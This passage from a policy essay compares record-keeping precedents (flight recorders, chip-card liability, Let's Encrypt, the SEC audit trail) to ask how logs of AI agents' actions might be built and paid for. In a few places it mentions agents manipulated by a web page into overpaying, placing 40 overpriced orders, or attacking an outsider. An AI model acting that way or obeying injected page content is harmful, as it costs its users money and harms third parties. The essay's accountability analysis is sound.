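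The evidence that this happens in practice is weak. *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, a promotional profile from whyyoushouldjoin, describes AIUC's insurance as "priced on the audit". If so, a company that does well in the audit may pay less. But the certification process includes more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to InsurTech Insights. A company can also meet the logging requirement without recording approvals. The price could therefore depend on how well the agent behaves and hardly at all on the quality of its records.

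An insurer could get around some of this by collecting the records itself. *AI exclusions are spreading* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports that Harbor, a startup that raised $10 million in October, plans to monitor every agent a customer runs, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk. Harbor would see both the failures and the far more numerous actions that went well, and it needs both to estimate a failure rate. Customers would no longer have to judge the quality of the log, because Harbor would use it every day with its own money at stake. However, Harbor would have little reason to share the data with other insurers, and an outsider with a claim would have to ask for evidence from the company that might have to pay the claim.

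## What got record-keeping built in other fields

Other industries have also needed records that cost one company money and mostly help others. Four of them offer a rough test of the explanations so far, because each built its record-keeping tools in response to a different kind of pressure.

| Case | Who paid | Who was meant to gain | What changed the incentive | Time to wide use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
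| Flight recorders in the US | Airlines | Later passengers, on any airline | A federal rule in 1957 | About a year, after two failed rules in the 1940s |
| Chip cards in the US | Banks and shops | Banks, shops and cardholders | From 2015, fraud losses fell on whichever side lacked chips | Seven years to reach nearly 90% of in-person payments |
| Web encryption | Donors, sponsors and larger websites | People who visit websites | Free certificates from 2015 and browser warnings | Four years to go from 39% to over 80% of page loads |
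| Consolidated Audit Trail | Exchanges and brokers | Regulators and investors | A federal rule in 2012 | 12 years |

### Flight recorders

The evidence in a flight recorder helps every airline that flies the same model of aircraft, so the airline that buys the recorder gets only part of the benefit. Much the same is true of a deployer that keeps an AI agent's log.

After a series of crashes in the early 1940s, the US Civil Aeronautics Board ordered airlines to carry recorders. According to *Aviation Recorder Overview* (Grossi, 2006), the board extended the deadline three times and withdrew the rule in 1944 because no suitable device was available. A second rule, in 1947, failed within a year for the same reason. The rule that worked came in 1957, four years after the first practical crash-protected recorder. It gave airlines until July 1958 to equip aircraft over 12,500 pounds that flew above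 25,000 feet, and the new market attracted more manufacturers.

Regulation was therefore only part of the cause, since it achieved nothing until the technology was ready. A workable design wasn't enough either. The Australian scientist David Warren had combined a data recorder and a voice recorder in one box by 1958, but Australia's aviation authorities showed little interest at first, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

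Investigators also use other recording devices, which Grossi says were designed mainly for maintenance or daily operations. Observability tools for agents similarly serve both operations and investigations.

For older aircraft designs, the 1957 rule stayed almost unchanged for 30 years. Accident investigators kept asking for better recorders, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept refusing because of the cost. A stricter rule in 1972 exempted designs certified before October 1969, so a newly built Boeing 737 could still fly with a recorder that met the 1957 standard. Many of these recorders scratched lines on metal foil that moved six inches an hour, so the last minute of a flight took up a tenth of an inch.

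The FAA did not require digital recorders until the late 1980s, after several prominent accidents. One of the new rules, *Flight Recorders and Cockpit Voice Recorders*, reports a review of accidents and incidents from January 1983 to February 1986. In 37 of the recorders (48%), at least one measurement had been malfunctioning before the accident or incident. The airlines had installed the recorders, but many of the records were incomplete. A legal duty to log what AI agents do could also produce incomplete records if nobody checks the logs until something goes wrong.

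### Chip cards and the liability shift

The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds the same data every time, so a thief who copies it can make a working counterfeit. A chip creates a new code for each transaction, which is evidence that the genuine card was present. This works only if the bank has issued a chip card and the shop has a terminal that can read it.

No American law required banks to issue chip cards or shops to accept them. *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018) explains that the card's issuer, usually a bank, had generally borne the losses from in-person fraud. From October 2015, the card networks made the shop bear the loss from a counterfeit card if the bank had issued a chip card and the shop couldn't read the chip. If both the bank and the shop had adopted chip technology, or neither had, the bank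 still covered the loss.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that counterfeit cards used at one shop cost a bank $10,000 a year. Chips would end these losses if the bank spent $4,000 on cards and the shop spent $4,000 on a terminal. Under the old rule, the bank bears the loss, so the shop has no reason to buy a terminal, and the bank's chips are useless without one. Under the new rule, the bank can issue chip cards and pass the $10,000 loss to the shop, so it gains $6,000 even if the shop does nothing. The shop then does better to buy the terminal, though it ends up $4,000 worse off than under the old rule. Together, the bank and the shop are $2,000 better off.

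In the earlier example of agent identifiers, early adopters lost money. With chip cards, the bank gained by going first.

Chip card adoption was fairly fast. Hayashi (2025), in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States*, reports that the share of in-person credit and ordinary debit card payments in which both the card and the terminal used chips rose from less than 5% in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *The EMV Chip Card Transition* (2016) put the expected cost of the transition at $6 billion or more.

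The financial pressure was uneven. In the first year, shops lost more than $900 to fraud per $1 million of swiped sales and about $2 per $1 million of chip sales, according to Hayashi and colleagues. At those rates, a shop with $200,000 in swiped sales would lose about $180 a year, which might not pay for a terminal. Some small and medium-sized shops had bought terminals but were still liable because they were waiting for certification.

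The new rule got chips into use, but its effect on fraud was disappointing. Hayashi finds that on debit networks that traditionally used signatures, counterfeit fraud was 0.090% of the value of in-person payments in 2015 and 0.091% in 2021. On networks that traditionally used PINs, it fell from 0.032% to 0.017%. Criminals could damage the chip on a counterfeit card so that the terminal read the stripe instead. On the signature networks, the rule mostly shifted losses from banks to shops and cardholders, whose loss rates rose while the banks' rate fell.

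The liability shift may not explain all of the adoption. The US was the last major country still using stripes, so counterfeiters had concentrated there, and Americans wanted cards that worked abroad. Britain moved almost entirely to chips between 2002 and 2006, and in many countries governments pushed the change. The technology also had to be open to competitors. Starting in 2014, Visa and Mastercard agreed to license part of it for free to smaller American debit networks, which feared that the two companies would shut them out.

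### Free certificates for websites

An encrypted website needs a certificate from a certificate authority, an organisation that first checks that the applicant controls the site's address. Visitors get much of the benefit, because nobody on the network between them and the site can read or change what they see. The site's owner used to have to pay for the certificate and set it up.

*Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) reports that the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a basic certificate in 2015. Installing one often took an administrator more than an hour. That December, the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG) opened Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates automatically and for free, with funding from sponsors and donors. It had issued 538 million certificates by January 2019, and ISRG had 13 full-time staff that May.

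Encrypted page loads rose from 39% to over 80% worldwide in the four years after Let's Encrypt issued its first certificates, according to ISRG (2019). The founders of Let's Encrypt, who wrote much of the 2019 paper, credit the service with significant growth in encryption. But only 3.6% of new secure connections by users of a test version of Firefox relied on its certificates, according to the same paper. Most connections go to large sites, which could already afford to pay for certificates.

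Free certificates therefore can't explain most of the rise in encrypted traffic. Browsers probably contributed by marking unencrypted sites as insecure, which gave even large sites a reason to encrypt. Concern about government surveillance was also growing.

The free service made more difference to small websites. Most sites that adopted Let's Encrypt had never used encryption before. About 200 hosting companies built it into their services, and many of their customers got a certificate without having to do anything. Software frameworks for building agents could do the same for records by storing the approver's name and protecting the log by default.

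### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The Consolidated Audit Trail most resembles a shared log of agents' actions, because it tracks stock and option orders across US markets. Before it existed, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the exchanges had to combine separate records. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes that process as slow and prone to error, partly because some records shared no identifying fields. An investigator trying to match a deployer's log to a tool vendor's has the same problem.

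The SEC proposed the audit trail in May 2010, weeks after the "flash crash", when share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. It adopted the rule in 2012 and approved a detailed plan in 2016, and the exchanges reported full implementation in July 2024. The rule made every exchange take part, which removed the risk that each would wait for the others. Full implementation still took 12 years from the rule's adoption, in an industry with standard products, licensed firms and a powerful regulator.

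The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Comment Letter in Response to the SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail Concept Release* says the audit trail cost $1 billion to set up, against an estimate of $65 million. Its 2025 budget reached $248 million, against an estimate of $55.8 million a year. The committee blames the overruns on how the audit trail is funded.

Yearly costs rose partly because the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024, far more than the planned 14.6 trillion or so records a year. The original estimate works out at $3.82 per million records, and the 2025 budget at about $1.61 per million events at 2024 volumes. The two counts may not match exactly, but the system seems to have processed each record more cheaply than planned. Higher volume is a weaker explanation for the overrun in set-up costs. Logs of agents' actions could also become more expensive if use grows faster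 than storage prices fall.

The parties have also fought over who should pay. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (2025) threw out an SEC order that let the exchanges pass all their costs on to brokers. In *ASA, Citadel Securities File Lawsuit Challenging SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail Funding Order*, the American Securities Association announces a later suit and objects to giving every investor an "Orwellian customer ID".

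Because of privacy objections, the SEC made several decisions from 2020 to 2026 that let the exchanges stop collecting investors' names, addresses and dates of birth, and delete older data. Regulators can use the audit trail to follow an order through the markets, but to find out whose order it was, they still have to ask brokers through an older system.

In March 2026, the SEC also approved shorter data retention and other cuts, which it expects to save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026). In November, it proposed taking over the audit trail from 29 exchanges and associations and asking Congress to fund it. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

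None of this shows whether audit trails are worth their cost. A mandate can produce too much record-keeping as well as too little, and companies that complain about the expense sometimes have reasons beyond self-interest.

### Buying a chair through an agent

Agents come closest to having a similar system in payments. Mastercard announced Agent Pay in April 2025, with payment tokens tied to a particular registered agent. In September, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. That month, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published a protocol that uses payment tokens limited to one seller and a maximum amount. In October, Visa announced the Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets a shop's website check that a request comes from an agent Visa has approved.

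Suppose an employee asks an agent to buy a black office chair for up to $300. In the first version of Google's protocol, if the employee is present for the purchase, the shop signs a cart that lists the chair and its price, and the employee reviews the cart and signs it with a key on their own device. If the employee isn't present, they sign their instructions in advance, including the price limit and an expiry date, and the agent buys a chair that matches the instructions. The card network and the bank also receive a separate record showing that an agent took part and whether the employee was present.

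The shop can check that the signatures are valid, the permission hasn't expired and the price is within the limit. If it finds the instructions too vague, it can ask the employee to confirm the purchase. It can't tell whether the employee read the cart before signing, and the low refusal rates in Anthropic's experiment with coding prompts suggest that many people wouldn't.

| Dispute | What the signed records show | What they leave open |
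| --- | --- | --- |
| The employee denies ordering the chair | Someone used the employee's key | Whether that person was the employee |
| The chair is grey, and the employee signed the cart | Whether the cart said "grey" | Whether the employee noticed |
| The chair is grey, and the employee signed only instructions | The agent departed from the word "black" | Whether the developer, the deployer or the shop should pay |
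| The shop sends a different chair from the one in its cart | What the shop promised | What was in the box |
| A web page tricked the agent into overpaying, but the price was under $300 | A valid purchase within the limit | Why the agent chose that chair |

In the last dispute, an investigator would need a provenance record of the pages the agent read, which the signatures don't supply. The agent in the earlier example might have had a valid signature for each of the 40 overpriced orders.

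Card networks have a way to settle many such disputes. Hayashi and colleagues describe how a cardholder reports a payment to the bank, which applies the network's rules and can take the money back from the shop. The shop can then contest the decision. Shops generally bear the losses from online purchase fraud, so they have a financial reason to want a signature that proves the customer agreed. The stranger who received the misdirected email has no such process, and no company in the chain has agreed to common rules about who pays.

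This probably helps explain why payment protocols had signed permissions so early, while MCP's latest roadmap doesn't list audit trails. But it's also much easier to put a purchase's price, seller and list of goods in a signed record than an instruction like "write to the customer about their order". Card networks also earn fees on purchases, so they would want shops to accept agents even if nobody worried about disputes.

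The history of 3-D Secure suggests that membership rules and loss allocation aren't enough to get a tool adopted. The card networks developed it as a way for online shoppers to prove their identity to their bank. It works only if the shop, the bank and the cardholder all use it. Shops that used it could generally pass fraud losses to the bank, but only about 3% of American merchants used a method based on it in 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service. Many shops feared that an extra step would lose them customers. Agent payment protocols could meet the same resistance if users often have to come back to sign.

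The announcements also include little about use. In December 2025, Visa reported that it and its partners had completed hundreds of transactions started by agents. The number has probably grown a lot since, but American consumers were already making 75 billion card payments a year in 2011. A partner list shows only that companies are interested. Better evidence would be the number of disputes that banks and shops have settled with these signed records, and how often the records changed the result. Payment tools seem to be ahead of other accountability tooling in design, but it isn't clear that they are ahead in use.

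### Matching the remedy to the failure

Each market failure discussed so far needs a different remedy, and the four cases give some idea of how well those remedies might work.

| Failure | Remedy | Closest precedent | Main difficulty with agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deployers don't bear the harm to outsiders | Liability that increases when records are missing | The chip-card liability shift | Outsiders may not know whom to claim against |
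| Companies wait for one another | A common standard, with a reason to join early | Chip cards | No network can set rules for every operator |
| Nobody wants to pay for a shared tool | Public or charitable funding | Let's Encrypt | Checking a person's identity is hard to automate |
| Buyers can't judge quality | Certification based on tests | Crash tests for flight recorders | Agents change often and fail in many ways |

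A liability rule modelled on the one for chip cards would charge a loss to whichever company in the chain couldn't produce its part of the record. If the deployer could show what its employee approved but the tool vendor couldn't show what its software did to the address, the vendor would pay. Each company would then gain from keeping good records before the others did. A large platform could put this rule in its contracts without waiting for a new law.

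The comparison with cards fails when the victim is an outsider. Banks and shops have contracts with the card networks, but Scott Shambaugh had none with the operator of the agent that attacked him. A fraudulent payment is also for a known amount and appears on the cardholder's statement, whereas the harm from leaked data is hard to value and may go unnoticed. Even when companies share losses, victims don't necessarily do better. On the signature debit networks, cardholders' loss rate rose after the shift even though the rules protecting them hadn't changed.

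For outsiders, the law may therefore also need to require record-keeping, as it did for flight recorders. But that comparison is limited too, because crashes are hard to miss, every airliner has a registration number, and a public agency with legal powers investigates. Agents can do harm that nobody notices, and anyone can run one at home. A flight recorder also stores a fixed list of measurements, while an agent's log may contain private messages from people who never agreed to its use.

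Common standards help only if companies have a reason to adopt them. Signed records took 12 years to cover most internet routes without a general mandate, and the Consolidated Audit Trail took just as long even though it was mandatory. The audit trail also shows the drawbacks of putting everything in one database. Companies could instead keep their own logs in a common format and answer requests from authorised investigators, much as brokers do under the SEC's older system. This would reduce the privacy risk and the cost of central storage, but investigators would depend on each company to keep its records and hand them over.

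Public or charitable funding suits tools that are cheap to copy and that many companies need, such as software for writing protected logs or an outside service that stores the logs' latest hashes. Let's Encrypt kept its costs low by checking only whether an applicant controlled a web address, which a computer can do. Aas and colleagues point out that checking an organisation's legal identity requires documents and manual work. A free service could therefore give agents stable identifiers fairly cheaply, but linking each one to a real person or company would cost much more.

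Free tools may also need outside pressure to be adopted. Browsers pushed websites to use encryption by flagging those that didn't, and Chan and colleagues suggest that a certification system could similarly warn people and other agents not to deal with an agent that lacks certain safeguards. But a few browsers handle most visits to websites, while agents have no single equivalent because they can work through email, web pages or direct connections to other software. An operator whose agent was flagged in one place might therefore use another.

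Flight recorders are the more encouraging example for certification. The early standard required a recorder to survive a shock of 100 g (100 times the force of gravity) and 30 minutes in a fire at 1,100°C. Grossi reports that crashes still destroyed or badly damaged some recorders, so the FAA raised the shock test to 1,000 g and moved the recorders towards the tail. A certifier of agent logs could likewise make its tests harder whenever a certified log failed in a real incident. It would have to retest more often, though, because a developer can change an agent overnight.

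Web certificates are a less encouraging example. Certificate authorities charged more for certificates that required checking the owner's legal identity, and browsers displayed these differently. Aas and colleagues cite research showing that users didn't notice or understand the difference, and the major browsers dropped or planned to drop the special display. Even so, more than 83% of the 100 most popular sites had bought certificates with these identity checks. Companies could likewise end up paying for agent-log certificates that few of their customers can interpret.
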